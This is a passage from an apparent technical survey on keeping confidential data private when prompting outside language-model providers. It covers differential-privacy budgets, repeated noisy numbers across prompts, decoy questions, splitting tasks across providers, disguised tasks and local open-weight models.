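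A privacy budget caps the total ε. Each release uses up part of the budget, and the agency stops releasing results when none is left. If the agency fixes the ε values in advance, it can decide when to stop without looking at the data, so stopping reveals nothing about anyone. This keeps refusals from leaking information, which is the problem simulatable auditing was designed to prevent.

The same rule protects patients like Alice. If each hospital had published with ε = 0.5, the two releases together could shift the odds about her by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7. Neither hospital would need to know what the other had published, which is the advantage Ganta and colleagues emphasise.

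But the limits can be added only if each one still holds for someone who has read the earlier releases. The masked bit breaks this condition because its two fragments each have an ε of 0 alone but together reveal the secret. Drawing fresh noise for every release prevents this.

Simple addition assumes that every release turns out as badly as possible. In practice, some outputs point towards the truth and others away from it, so part of the effect usually cancels. Cynthia Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan used this in 2010 to prove a second limit, called advanced composition. For m releases with the same ε, the total is at most

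ε√(2m ln(1/δ)) + mε(e^ε − 1)

Here δ is a small allowance for failure. The definition becomes Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ, so rare outputs may exceed the usual limit. With δ = 0.00001, the two rules give:

| Releases | ε of each | Total by addition | Total by advanced composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.5 | 8 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 1.6 |

For the 1,000 tiny releases, the formula lowers the limit on the odds factor from about 22,000 to about 5, apart from the allowance δ. For the 16 larger releases, it gives a higher limit than addition does. Both limits are valid, so the agency can use the smaller one.

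Advanced composition helps when there are many releases, each with a small ε. With the same δ, it gives a smaller total than addition once there are 24 releases at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 0.5 it takes 187 releases. The total ε is then about 93, which offers practically no protection. Above about ε = 0.69 per release, this formula never does better than addition.

### Why prompts rarely fit a budget

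With a privacy budget, the organisation could record the ε of each fragment, add up the values and stop at the limit, without asking a model to guess what a reader might infer. But a budget is harder to apply to prompts than to counts, because the organisation must first decide what to treat as one input. In a census, that is one person's record, but in a week of prompts it could be a word, a message, a customer or the whole takeover. The guarantee covers only the unit the organisation chooses.

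Some systems protect text one word at a time. They replace each word at random, usually with a similar one. For two texts that differ in a single word, they prove a limit on the ratio between the probabilities of producing the same output. If the texts differ in 20 words and ε is 0.5 for each, that limit rises to e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Descriptions of a shipbuilder and a bank differ in far more than one word, so the guarantee for them is much weaker. The replacements may also fail to hide the fact that the passage implies, since a reader learns the same thing from "dockyard" as from "shipyard".

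The firm could instead choose the target company, which is what it wants to hide, as the input. It would then need to know how much the text can change when the target changes. A count can change by at most 1, but free text has no obvious measure of distance and no obvious maximum. The strict definition also requires any outgoing prompt to be nearly as likely whichever company is the target, so a firm buying a bank would have to be almost as likely to send a detailed question about shipbuilding contracts as a firm buying a shipbuilder.

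The form with fixed wording and three fields solves the first two problems, because each field has four possible values. The firm could randomise each field with PRISM's formula for names and places, which keeps the true value with probability e^ε / (e^ε + 3).

| ε per field | Chance that one field is correct | Chance that all three are correct | Total ε | Largest possible change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
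| 0.5 | 35% | 4.5% | 1.5 | 4.5 times |
| 2 | 71% | 36% | 6 | 403 times |
| 5 | 98% | 94% | 15 | 3.3 million times |

The first setting gives the firm real protection, but each field is wrong nearly two-thirds of the time, and more than 95 per cent of completed forms contain at least one wrong field. At the last setting, the questions are almost always right, but the guarantee is worthless. The firm could repeat a question until the correct country came up, but each attempt would use more of the budget.

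Statisticians can tolerate noise better than the firm can because they usually study groups, and an error of two people hardly matters in a count of 5,000. The firm needs an answer about one country's merger rules, so rules from another country are no use to it.

Privacy budgets suit some of the data organisations send to outside models. If a hospital wants help interpreting its admission counts, it can add noise to them before sending them and deduct the privacy loss from every table from one budget. All departments that use data on the same patients have to share that budget, because otherwise two departments could each use the full amount.

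## Protecting numbers that recur across prompts

Many confidential numbers are sent repeatedly without changing, unlike a hospital's admissions tables, where each new table can be counted against a privacy budget. For example, a bakery sends the same unit cost twice if it asks an outside model to price a wholesale order one week and review its margins the next. Software that disguises the number can either generate a new disguised value for each prompt or reuse the old one.

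A number that stays the same across prompts is usually less safe with a new disguise each time than with one reused disguise, even though new disguises keep any two prompts from sharing a secret. If software adds new random noise to a $4.00 cost in each prompt, some errors are too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel when the provider averages the values. Averaging n independent copies divides the typical error by √n, so 16 prompts leave about a quarter of the error in a single prompt. If the software instead sends the same wrong number 16 times, the provider learns nothing more about the cost after the first.

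Researchers have both measured this form of leakage against known values and proved limits on it, which nobody has managed for ordinary prose.

### Remembered noise in telemetry

Software companies met this problem when they collected usage statistics. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google used in its Chrome browser for users who had agreed to send reports. It builds on a survey method from the 1960s. Before answering a sensitive yes-or-no question, the respondent secretly flips a coin. On tails, they tell the truth. On heads, they flip again and let the second coin choose the answer. The answer is true 75 per cent of the time, so the respondent can plausibly deny any single one. But if someone answers the same question 100 times, flipping afresh each time, and says yes 75 times, the odds that the true answer is yes are about 7 × 10²³ to 1, assuming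 even odds at the start.

RAPPOR therefore randomises the true answer once, stores the result and bases every later report on it. It also adds fresh noise to each report, because repeating the same random bits would make the browser trackable. A collector with many reports can average out the fresh noise, but this recovers only the stored answer, which is still noisy.

The protection weakens when the true value changes predictably. Someone who reports their age in days has a new value, and so new noise, every day, although all the values correspond to one birth date. Erlingsson and colleagues suggest stopping after a certain number of reports or increasing the noise exponentially.

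### Disguising numbers in prompts

*Prϵϵmpt* (Roy Chowdhury, Glukhov et al., 2025) describes a sanitizer, spelled Preempt here, that encrypts some details and adds noise to others. If the answer depends only on a detail's format, Preempt encrypts the detail into another of the same format, so one 16-digit card number becomes another. If the remote model has to calculate with the value, as with an age or a salary, Preempt adds noise that makes nearby values hard to tell apart but not distant ones. The provider may therefore learn that someone is middle-aged, but not their exact age.

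Each user's encryption key stays fixed, but Preempt generates new noise in every session because it deliberately keeps no record of earlier prompts. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues argue that such a record would store sensitive information and make it harder to honour people's legal right to have their data deleted. Within a single prompt, Preempt can keep related numbers consistent. If the user supplies the rule that an annual salary is 12 times the monthly one, Preempt adds noise to the monthly figure and multiplies the result by 12.

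Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative LLM Numerical Reasoning with Local Data Protection*, avoid noisy answers by asking the remote model for code. In their example, a local model turns a question about an airline's fuel costs into one about advertising revenue. Software then replaces the cost of 9,896 with 19,470 and its 23.6 per cent share of the total with 35. The remote model writes a short program that calculates the total from these two numbers, and the local machine runs it with the real ones to get the exact answer of 41,932.2.

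Most replacement numbers are random but keep the original order. To measure leakage, Zhang and colleagues used another model to check each outgoing text, and it classified 4 to 6 per cent of them as using information from the original. That test can't detect what a provider learns from several disguised versions of the same figures.

### What sixteen prompts reveal

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran that missing test in *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*. Real firms don't publish their unit costs, so the researchers invented 300 firms in six sectors and based most of the sectors' typical margins on US tax statistics. Sixty of the firms each asked 16 questions about the same products. The attacker was a provider that could link a firm's prompts and tell which number belonged to which product. It also knew the disguise method and the sector's typical prices, costs and margins.

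A margin here is the share of the price left after the unit cost. The attacker succeeded if its estimate was within 5 percentage points of the true margin or within 10 per cent of the true cost. Guessing from the sector statistics alone succeeded for 20 per cent of margins and 15 per cent of costs.

Li and colleagues tested four disguises:

- **Shared scaling** multiplies every amount of money in a prompt by one secret number, the key.
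- **Per-field scaling** uses a separate key for each amount.
- **Order-preserving replacement** follows Zhang and colleagues' description. A secret rule, called a map, turns each number into another while keeping larger numbers above smaller ones.
- **Preempt's noise** comes from the functions for money in its published code.

With a new secret for each prompt, the results were:

| Disguise | Margins recovered after 1 prompt | Margins recovered after 16 prompts | Rise in unit costs recovered |
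|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scaling | 100% | 100% | 41.1 points |
| Per-field scaling | 17.8% | 33.9% | 38.3 points |
| Order-preserving replacement | 25.0% | 59.4% | 6.1 points, possibly zero |
| Preempt's noise, ε = 2 | 18.9% | 51.1% | 23.9 points |

Most of these disguises would have passed a test on single prompts. Across all the products, the attacker did at most 4.4 points better than guessing when inferring margins from one prompt, except under shared scaling.

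To compare fresh and reused maps fairly, Li and colleagues used an attacker that considers the other products shown under the same map as well as the target product's price and cost. An attacker using only the target's price and cost would make reuse look safe whatever else leaked, because a reused map gives the same two numbers in every prompt. With fresh maps, the stronger attacker recovered 23.9 per cent of margins after one prompt and 53.9 per cent after 16. With one reused map, its recovery rose only from 23.9 to 24.4 per cent. The attacker's gain was 29.4 percentage points larger with fresh maps (95 per cent confidence interval 18.3 to 40.6).

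Reusing one map limits leakage because each prompt shows part of the same disguised list, so all the prompts together can reveal no more than the complete disguised list would. The proof of this limit requires that the true values stay the same and that the firm decides in advance which numbers each prompt will show. Leakage can still grow up to the limit, because later prompts may show new parts of the list. A more exact attacker gained 5.6 points over 16 prompts with a reused map, and the data are consistent with anything from no gain to about 14 points.

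Except for Preempt at its noisiest setting, the gains from fresh secrets persisted in further tests where the attacker's statistics came from a different model of the economy and where prices and costs varied by about 5 per cent between prompts. Having a language model read the surrounding prose added at most 2.5 points, though the invented firms' prose contained few clues about their prices.

### How fast fresh scaling keys leak

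For scaling, the researchers derived the rate exactly. Suppose a product costs $100 and each prompt multiplies that cost by a key between 0.1 and 10, with the key's logarithm uniformly distributed. The first prompt uses the key 0.5 and shows $50, so the true cost must be between $5 and $500. The second uses the key 6 and shows $600, so the cost must be between $60 and $6,000. Only costs from $60 to $500 fit both prompts.

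Every further prompt can narrow the range, because the largest number shown sets the lower limit and the smallest sets the upper one. On a logarithmic scale, the keys are random points on a line of length ln(10/0.1) = ln(100), or about 4.61. With n random points, the average gap between each end of the line and the nearest point is 1/(n + 1) of its length. The attacker's remaining uncertainty is exactly those two end gaps, so its expected width is

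2 × ln(100) / (n + 1)

Converting the width back from logarithms gives a typical ratio between the highest and lowest possible costs:

| Prompts | Expected logarithmic width | Highest possible cost divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 100 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 6.3 |
| 8 | 1.02 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 1.7 |

The range narrows faster than averaging reduces noise. Sixteen prompts cut its width to less than an eighth, compared with a quarter for the typical error of an average. The attacker can also use sector statistics, which make some costs in the remaining range much more plausible than others.

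### When fresh secrets are safe, and when reuse fails

Fresh secrets don't leak more over time if each prompt depends only on some feature of the numbers that the firm is willing to reveal. If a map uses only the order of the numbers, any number of fresh maps reveals only that order. The version Li and colleagues tested leaked more because it divided a public number line into 64 fixed intervals. A number's replacement therefore depended on its position on that line, and each new map gave the attacker another rough estimate of that position. Li and colleagues couldn't find Zhang and colleagues' code, and the description of that system leaves unclear how it sets its intervals, so the 59.4 per cent may not apply to it.

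If the remote model only has to write code, the firm could send made-up numbers unrelated to the real ones. These only need to make sense in the question, for example with costs below prices. Averaging the numbers across repeated prompts would then reveal nothing about the true values, although the wording could still leak information.

Modular masking is also safe no matter how often the firm repeats it. Software adds a random number and wraps the result around at a fixed limit, as a clock does after 12. Every result is equally likely whatever the true number was, but the remote model can't do ordinary arithmetic with the masked results.

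Preempt at ε = 0.5 is a weaker exception. The attacker's success with margins rose by 8.3 points over 16 prompts, but the gain was no longer clear once prices and costs varied by 1 per cent between prompts. This much noise can also make the numbers useless. Even at ε = 1, the published code typically changed a bakery's prices by 83 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a construction subcontractor's, because it treated everything from $2 to $99 as part of a range extending to $1,000.

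That code has another flaw, which reusing the noise would not fix. It sets the range from the private value itself, so a true price of $99 can produce an output of $2 but a true price of $100 can't. An attacker can sometimes rule out values from this alone. Li and colleagues suggest fixing the range in advance and storing one noisy value for each number, but they tested neither change.

Shared scaling fails whether the key is fresh or reused. In one test prompt, a jacket's price of $104.03 and unit cost of $90.01 appeared as $195.47 and $169.13. The margin is 13.5 per cent in both cases, because multiplying price and cost by the same key doesn't change their ratio.

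### Adding noise once and calculating the rest

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents RootGuard, a system that adds noise once to each basic value, or "root", and stores the noisy result on the trusted side. RootGuard answers every later request from these stored values, including requests for figures that depend on several of them.

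One of their examples is FIB-4, a score for the risk of liver scarring:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelet count × √ALT)

AST and ALT are liver enzymes measured in a blood test. Once the provider has noisy versions of all four FIB-4 inputs, it can calculate a noisy score itself, so sending it that score reveals nothing new. The same is true of any formula applied to the noisy inputs, because post-processing doesn't weaken differential privacy. Even a malicious service that chooses its own questions can therefore learn no more than it could from the noisy inputs alone.

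A system that instead calculates FIB-4 from the real values and adds separate noise to the result gives the provider another independent clue about those values. The clue can be much stronger than you would expect from the noise setting. Suppose x ranges from 1 to 100, and the system sends x and 1/x, each with independent noise proportional to its range. If x changes from 1 to 2, it moves by about 1 per cent of its range, which the noise can easily hide, but 1/x falls from 1 to 0.5, about half its range, which the same relative noise can't hide.

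Anshumaan and colleagues prove that the effective ε can grow by a factor of up to the formula's steepest slope, measured relative to the two ranges. For 1/x, that factor is 100 in the worst case. Near x = 100, 1/x hardly changes, so releasing it separately reveals little. Their attack experiments only repeated requests for the basic values, so they did not measure how much this amplification helps an attacker in practice.

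### Testing RootGuard

The researchers tested eight medical formulas, each on 200 men from a US health survey. In the attack test, the attacker knew the method, requested values repeatedly and calculated the most likely true ones. The table shows the attacker's average error for the value most exposed under RootGuard's preferred settings, so a higher number means better privacy.

| Requests before the final task | New noise each time | RootGuard, budget split equally | RootGuard, budget weighted by importance |
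|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| 8 | 8.6% | 22.4% | 15.1% |
| 16 | 5.9% | 22.4% | 15.1% |

The paper's summary of its contributions instead gives a fall in error from 21.8 to 6.2 per cent under new noise, which doesn't match its results tables or its conclusion. When the attacker also knew population statistics, its average error across all the basic values fell from 10.2 to 3.2 per cent. On either measure, the attacker ended with about a third of its original error.

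RootGuard's results stay flat by design, since 16 copies of one number hold no more information than one copy. The weighted version, shown in the last column, puts less noise on the values that most affect the formula, so after a single request it protected the most exposed value slightly worse than new noise did. From four requests onwards, it protected that value better.

RootGuard also made the medical results more accurate. Both methods had the same total privacy budget, which allowed ε = 0.1 for each answer under new noise. The average error in the final score was 7.8 per cent with RootGuard and 20.3 per cent with new noise. The weighted rate of patients put in the wrong risk category was 7.0 per cent with RootGuard and 15.7 per cent with new noise. Results were similar in a further 21,600 sessions where a small language model handled the requests.

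This advantage comes from how each method allocates the budget, not from reuse itself. The FIB-4 test allowed for nine rounds of requests, so the total ε was 0.9. Adding new noise to every answer uses 0.1 each time, whereas RootGuard can divide the whole 0.9 among the four basic values, or 0.225 each if split equally. Each value therefore gets less than half as much noise. If RootGuard used the same noise per value as the other method, its scores would be about equally inaccurate, but repetition would not weaken its privacy.

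Equal splitting alone reduced the error to 11.4 per cent, which is most of the improvement. The weighted version also requires the formula. For a published formula such as FIB-4, the trusted side could calculate the score itself from the real values. RootGuard is more useful when an outside service processes the values further in a way the data owner can't reproduce.

### The costs of reuse

Reused noise never averages out for the user either. If it turns a $4.00 unit cost into $4.60, the bakery gets advice based on $4.60 every time it asks. New noise for each prompt would let the bakery average several answers, but the provider could also average the noisy costs to estimate the real one. Disguises that the local side can reverse exactly, such as scaling, avoid this error when the remote model returns code or a formula. With noise, the bakery should recheck any important decision locally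 using the real cost.

Reuse also makes prompts easier to link. If a jacket priced at $195.47 appears in prompts from two accounts, the prompts probably come from the same firm. Preempt's fixed encryption key makes names linkable in the same way, because a person's name always gets the same substitute. The firm loses little if all its prompts already go through one account, but the repeated number can undo the benefit of separate accounts or an anonymising proxy. RAPPOR's second layer of noise would make the link less obvious, but it would also make the numbers even less accurate.

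If every amount is disguised with the same key, a provider that learns one real price can recover the rest. The jacket's real price of $104.03 is probably on the firm's website. A provider that finds it can divide the disguised price, $195.47, by the real one to get the key, 1.879. It can then divide the other amounts by the key to recover the unit cost of every product in every prompt that used it. Using a new shared key for each prompt limits the damage to prompts that include a known price. It is safer to give each number its own noise and reuse that noise whenever the number recurs, because learning the error in one number reveals nothing about the error in another.

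The firm must also protect its table of real and disguised numbers, the kind of record that Preempt was designed to avoid. It could do without the table by generating each number's noise from a secret key and the number's label, but anyone who stole the key could remove the noise from all the prompts.

Neither study shows how to handle values that change while the disguise stays in use. If a unit cost rises by 3 per cent and the firm keeps the same scaling key, the provider sees a rise of exactly 3 per cent. If the firm draws new noise after every small change, the provider again gets many independent readings of nearly the same number. A patient's monthly blood tests pose the same problem, but Anshumaan and colleagues tested only single sessions.

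Both studies also assume that the software finds every sensitive value. In tests by Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, Preempt's detector caught about 97 per cent of the personal details in short sentences and 92 per cent of the names in longer summaries. If it had a 3 per cent chance of missing a particular number in each prompt, independently of the others, the chance of sending the real number at least once in 16 prompts would be about 39 per cent. After one miss, the provider has the exact value, and if the firm reuses a shared scaling key, it can also work out the key.

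## Dividing a task into sub-questions, decoys and separate providers

Disguising the numbers in a prompt doesn't hide what the prompt is about. A provider that sees only false prices still learns that a bakery is planning a wholesale order. Some designs therefore divide a task so that no outside party can tell its purpose. The data owner can ask more general questions, mix real questions with false ones, send different questions to different companies, or have the remote model plan the work without seeing the values.

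### General sub-questions

*Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi et al., 2026) describes GTKA, a system that replaces one sensitive question with nine general ones. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know how the Wnt/β-catenin signalling pathway controls genes in cartilage cells. GTKA replaces this with questions about how a signal can stop a cell from breaking down a protein, how proteins that can't bind DNA influence genes, and how proteins enter the nucleus. A local model then uses the replies to answer the original question.

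GTKA trains two local models against each other. The generator writes four alternative groups of nine questions, and the attacker reads each group and tries to write the original question. Each group then gets a score:

R = ⅔ × quality − ⅓ × leakage

Quality measures how closely the final answer matches a reference answer in meaning, and leakage measures how closely the attacker's guess matches the original question. The generator learns to prefer the best group of questions to the worst, the attacker trains on the new questions, and this cycle repeats five times. The penalty covers what the questions reveal together, as in the MosaicLeaks training.

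The table shows one of the two biomedical tests, which used a 3-billion-parameter local model. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words an answer shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the leakage test, an attacker saw what each method sent out and ranked a list of passages that included the true source of the question.

| Method | ROUGE-1 | True source ranked first |
|---|---|---|
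| Local model alone | 16.12 | – |
| Removing sensitive details | 16.58 | 21.48% |
| Replacing words in the prompt | 16.74 | 19.33% |
| Adding a dummy text | 17.86 | 19.89% |
| Altering the prompt's numerical form | 19.42 | 20.56% |
| GTKA | 21.35 | 18.41% |
| Remote model, original question | 24.96 | Not reported |

GTKA closed about 59 per cent of the gap between the local and remote models in this test, and between 48 and 60 per cent in the other three, one biomedical and two legal. Word overlap is a crude measure of answer quality, but three experts also rated GTKA's answers more accurate than the best rival's, at 4.65 out of 5 against 4.17.

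The privacy gain is much smaller. Yao and colleagues don't give the number of passages on each list, but their other results imply at least 16. The attacker ranked the true source first in 18.41 per cent of cases and in the top three in 36.14 per cent. The average score was 0.284, where first place counts as 1, second as 1/2, third as 1/3 and so on. Even if every other top-three result was a third place, the top three would contribute 0.243 to that average. The remaining 63.86 per cent of cases would then average at most 0.064, which is less than the score for 15th place (0.067), so some true sources must have ranked 16th or lower.

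A random guess would therefore be right at most 6.25 per cent of the time, and the attacker was right about three times as often against GTKA. The attacker's success rate against GTKA was only 0.92 percentage points lower than against the best rival. With 2,575 test questions, a difference that small could be due to chance, although GTKA had the lowest rate in all four tests. Yao and colleagues report no score for an attacker who sees the original question, so their results don't show how much GTKA hides compared with asking the question directly.

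The experts were better attackers than the software, ranking the true source first in 21.67 per cent of cases. The remote model's replies can also reveal the subject. In the cartilage example, its reply to the first general question mentions Wnt and β-catenin as an illustration, so the provider's model had already made the connection that GTKA was meant to hide.

The paper's introduction describes sending the sub-questions to several providers, but in the experiments Yao and colleagues sent all nine to one. They suggest that using several could give better protection, at a higher cost.

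### Decoy questions

Decoy questions are cover traffic sent alongside a real question. The acquiring firm could send each of its three questions along with versions about other sectors, countries or sizes. If the observer can't tell which versions are real, the number of possible targets grows quickly:

| Decoys per real question | Questions sent | Companies that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 |
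| 1 | 6 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 3 | 12 | 64 |

Two decoys per question keep the firm above its limit of 10 companies. With three decoys, it asks about every sector, country and size on the list, so it would send the same 12 questions whichever company it wanted. The questions therefore reveal nothing about the target.

Using fewer decoys can fail when the firm repeats a question. Suppose it asks about South Korean merger filings on three days, each time with one other country chosen at random from the list. South Korea appears every day, so the observer can identify it as the real country unless the software picks the same decoy all three times, which has a 1 in 9 chance. As with noisy numbers, the firm should reuse the same decoys.

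The failures of decoys have been documented for longer in web search. Howe and Nissenbaum (2008) describe TrackMeNot, a browser extension released in 2006 that sends automatic searches to hide the user's own. It takes search terms from the web, updates its list of terms over time, and sends some searches in bursts to imitate a person.

In *On the Privacy of Web Search Based on Query Obfuscation*, Peddinti and Saxena tested TrackMeNot on the real searches of 60 AOL users. The attacker was a search engine that had two months of each user's earlier searches and had run TrackMeNot itself to collect examples of decoys. Standard software identified 48.88 per cent of the real searches on average and mistook only 0.02 per cent of the decoys for real ones. Sending more decoys didn't help. For one user, the best method found 56.25 per cent of the real searches whether TrackMeNot sent 30 decoys an hour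 or 10 a minute.

The attack depended on the user's own search history. The software found none of the user's real searches when the researchers trained it on somebody else's. A model provider that has kept a firm's old prompts has the same kind of history.

A second attack, described in *TrackMeNot-so-good-after-all* (Al-Rfou', Jannen and Patwardhan, 2012), needed no history. It relied on the fact that people search for related things in succession, while TrackMeNot picked its searches at random. The attack grouped searches by meaning and labelled the largest group as real. On two sets of searches from a single day, every search it labelled as real was real, but it found only 15 and 25 per cent of the real ones. On a set of 600 searches over several days, only 12.5 per cent of the searches it labelled as real were real, because the decoys had formed groups of their own.

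The firm's real questions would also form a group, especially if later ones build on earlier replies. To hide a whole conversation, the firm would need complete decoy projects, such as a plausible series of questions and follow-ups about buying a Japanese bank. Each project adds only one possible target, so presenting 10 companies as plausible targets would take nine decoy projects. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) tests a similar approach for AI agents that search the web, using decoys based on an invented persona whose traits conflict with the user's.

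Even with realistic decoys, designers have to balance hiding the topic of a query against hiding the exact query from someone who already knows the topic, as Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues (2023) prove in *Web Privacy*. A set of 16 questions could cover 16 topics with one question each, or four topics with four questions each. The first set hides the topic better, but an observer who learns the topic from elsewhere can pick out the real question. One attack on the decoy system TrackMeNot used only capitalisation. Houssiau, Liénart and colleagues also point out that once somebody breaks a decoy system, all the stored queries it was hiding become readable.

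Wang and colleagues tested decoys with current language models on 100 tasks. With 20 decoys, the cloud model's first guess about the kind of calculation or decision the user wanted was still right 18 to 30 per cent of the time. Using the decoys also took about 20 times as many tokens as asking directly. *SharedRequest* (2026) groups prompts that have the same instruction, which reduces the overhead of mixing real prompts with noisy variants.

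### Separate providers

The firm could instead send each of its three questions to a different provider, as under the Chinese Wall rule. It would stay within its limit with each provider and get all three answers from strong models. This works only if the providers don't pool what they receive, an assumption called non-collusion.

Dividing a task this way resembles secret sharing, the method Shamir published in 1979, but protects much less. In a simple version of secret sharing, the firm numbers the companies from 0 to 63 and splits the target's number, 23, into three shares. It picks two shares at random, say 50 and 12, and chooses the third so that the total is 23 after wrapping around at 64. The third share is 25, because 50 + 12 + 25 = 87 and 87 − 64 = 23. Someone who has only 50 and 12 learns nothing about the target, because each possible third share gives a different company and all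 are equally likely.

| Providers that pool their records | Companies that fit, secret sharing | Companies that fit, three ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 64 | 16 |
| Two | 64 | 4 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |

Ordinary questions can't match the middle column because each has to make sense to the model that answers it. A provider that receives only the number 50 can't explain shipbuilding contracts. Providers can compute on secret shares without reassembling them, but they have to run special software together. Splitting a task by meaning works with ordinary services, but each one learns whatever its question reveals.

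The non-collusion assumption can fail even if no provider means to cheat:

- **Resellers.** If the firm reaches all three models through one aggregator, it still has one observer who can read everything.
- **Shared hosting.** Two services may run on the same cloud company's computers, where one intruder or dishonest administrator might reach both. Models from different developers may also run at the same hosting company.
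- **Breaches.** A thief can break into several providers, as apparently happened in the Dragos study.

Sending the questions to separate providers can greatly reduce the risk. Suppose each of three providers has a 5 per cent chance of a breach that exposes the firm's question before the deal is public, and the breaches are independent. The chance that a thief gets at least two questions, leaving four companies or fewer, is about 0.7 per cent. The chance of getting all three is about 0.01 per cent. If all the questions pass through one reseller with the same 5 per cent risk, the chance of a thief getting all three is at least 5 per cent.

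Using more providers also raises the chance that at least one question leaks, in this example from 5 per cent with a single provider to about 14 per cent. Splitting therefore helps protect combinations of details, such as the target's sector, country and size, but not the existence of the deal, which a single question could reveal.

Before relying on separate providers, the firm should trace each route to the company that runs the model, and use direct accounts where it can. It should also remove shared code names and unusual wording that could link the questions. It then has to send each later question about the deal to a provider that would not learn too much by combining it with earlier ones, or keep the question local.

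### Planning without the values

Like PlanTwin, *PAAC* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) has the remote model write the plan and the local side carry it out. In one example, Alice has $1,234 in the bank, owes $1,000 in rent and wants to know what will be left. The remote model sees only the labels BALANCE and RENT, so it tells the local side to subtract RENT from BALANCE. The local software fills in the real values and gets $234.

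Altered figures can cause errors when the remote model does arithmetic on them. If the local software replaces the two amounts with $1,500 and $980, the remote model may subtract them and return $520. The software can convert $1,500 and $980 back to the real values, but it has no entry for $520. Labels prevent this because the remote model can't do arithmetic on them.

Yuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on school maths problems, using the same detector and remote model for both. With labels, 86 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 62 to 70 per cent with noisy numbers. The noisy-number results depended on the system repeating each calculation on the real values. Without this step, at most 3.3 per cent of answers were correct.

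A local model suggests which words are sensitive, and ordinary software replaces them with labels from a table it keeps throughout the task. This stops the local model from accidentally sending a value that is already in the table, but any value it fails to flag is still sent. Under the strictest privacy setting, 15.7 per cent of the private items in a set of airline customer-service tasks reached the remote model. The success rate was 64.0 per cent, compared with 84.7 per cent for the same system without protection.

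These leakage rates count only private text that appears word for word. Yuan and colleagues leave the labels unprotected because the remote model needs them to plan. A provider that reads BALANCE and RENT learns that someone is checking what they will have left after paying rent. If the plan calls for an outside tool, such as a web search, the tool's operator sees the real value.

Wang and colleagues measured how much such a plan reveals. With the sensitive values removed, the cloud model correctly guessed the setting of a task or the kind of calculation on its first try 93 to 99 per cent of the time. Their system, PriCon, therefore changes the task itself. For example, it can present sharing scarce medical supplies among hospitals as sharing computer chips among jobs. The cloud model returns a method for allocating the chips, and the local model uses it to allocate the medical supplies.

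This hides the setting but not the calculation, which the cloud model still guessed 31 to 59 per cent of the time. To hide both, PriCon turns the allocation into a route-finding problem. Each stage stands for a hospital, and each link for a number of units that the hospital could receive. Each link is weighted by the harm from the shortage that remains, so the route with the lowest total gives the best allocation. The provider sees only a question about routing messages through a network.

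When both were disguised, the cloud model's first guess was never right. PriCon used roughly four to five times as many tokens as asking directly, but far fewer than adding 20 decoys. Every method, including PriCon, solved every task, so the test can't show whether disguising a harder problem would make the answer worse. Wang and colleagues also didn't train an attacker to recognise disguised tasks, whereas Yao and colleagues trained one for sub-questions.

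A disguise works when the answer depends on the structure of a problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't suit questions about particular facts, such as the effects of a named medicine. The acquiring firm could disguise a calculation of how much debt it can afford, but not a question about South Korean merger filings. To learn the filing rules, it could ask about all four countries, use a provider that knows nothing else about the deal, or consult a local copy of the law.

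## Keeping readable text from the provider: local models, enclaves and encryption

Routers, decoys and disguised tasks leave the provider with text it can read, so someone has to judge what that text reveals. An organisation can avoid that judgement by giving the provider no readable text. It can do the whole task on its own model, send prompts to a secure enclave, run part of the remote model itself, or have the provider compute on encrypted data.

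### Doing everything locally

Running the model locally keeps all text inside the organisation, so none can accumulate outside it. The acquiring firm can ask its own model about the target's sector, country and size in a single prompt. However, the local model is weaker, and the firm needs hardware to run it.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the first drawback, lower capability, in days. The best open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337 on an index of model capability, a level that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days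 behind, so a firm that won't use a Chinese model is about six months behind the closed models. The closed developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

Other estimates are less favourable. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, so the gap on private ones is probably closer to what users notice.

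None of these leading models fits on a laptop. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each. Holding them in memory would take 44 top gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Hegghammer (2026), in *Are local LLMs worth it?*, estimates that hardware for open models of this class would cost £30,000 to £40,000.

Hegghammer, an academic who works with jihadist propaganda, spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards in 2024. The cards now run a 27-billion-parameter model that can probably do 70 per cent of the tasks Hegghammer gives to AI agents, but Hegghammer can't tell beforehand whether a task is one of them. Using data up to August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models running on one top gaming card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned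 to particular benchmarks.

Hegghammer now mostly uses a large open model that an outside company hosts, at a tenth to a twentieth of the price of the leading closed models. This is a sensible way to save money, but because the model doesn't run locally, the host can read every prompt. The model is therefore untrusted, even though anyone can download its weights.

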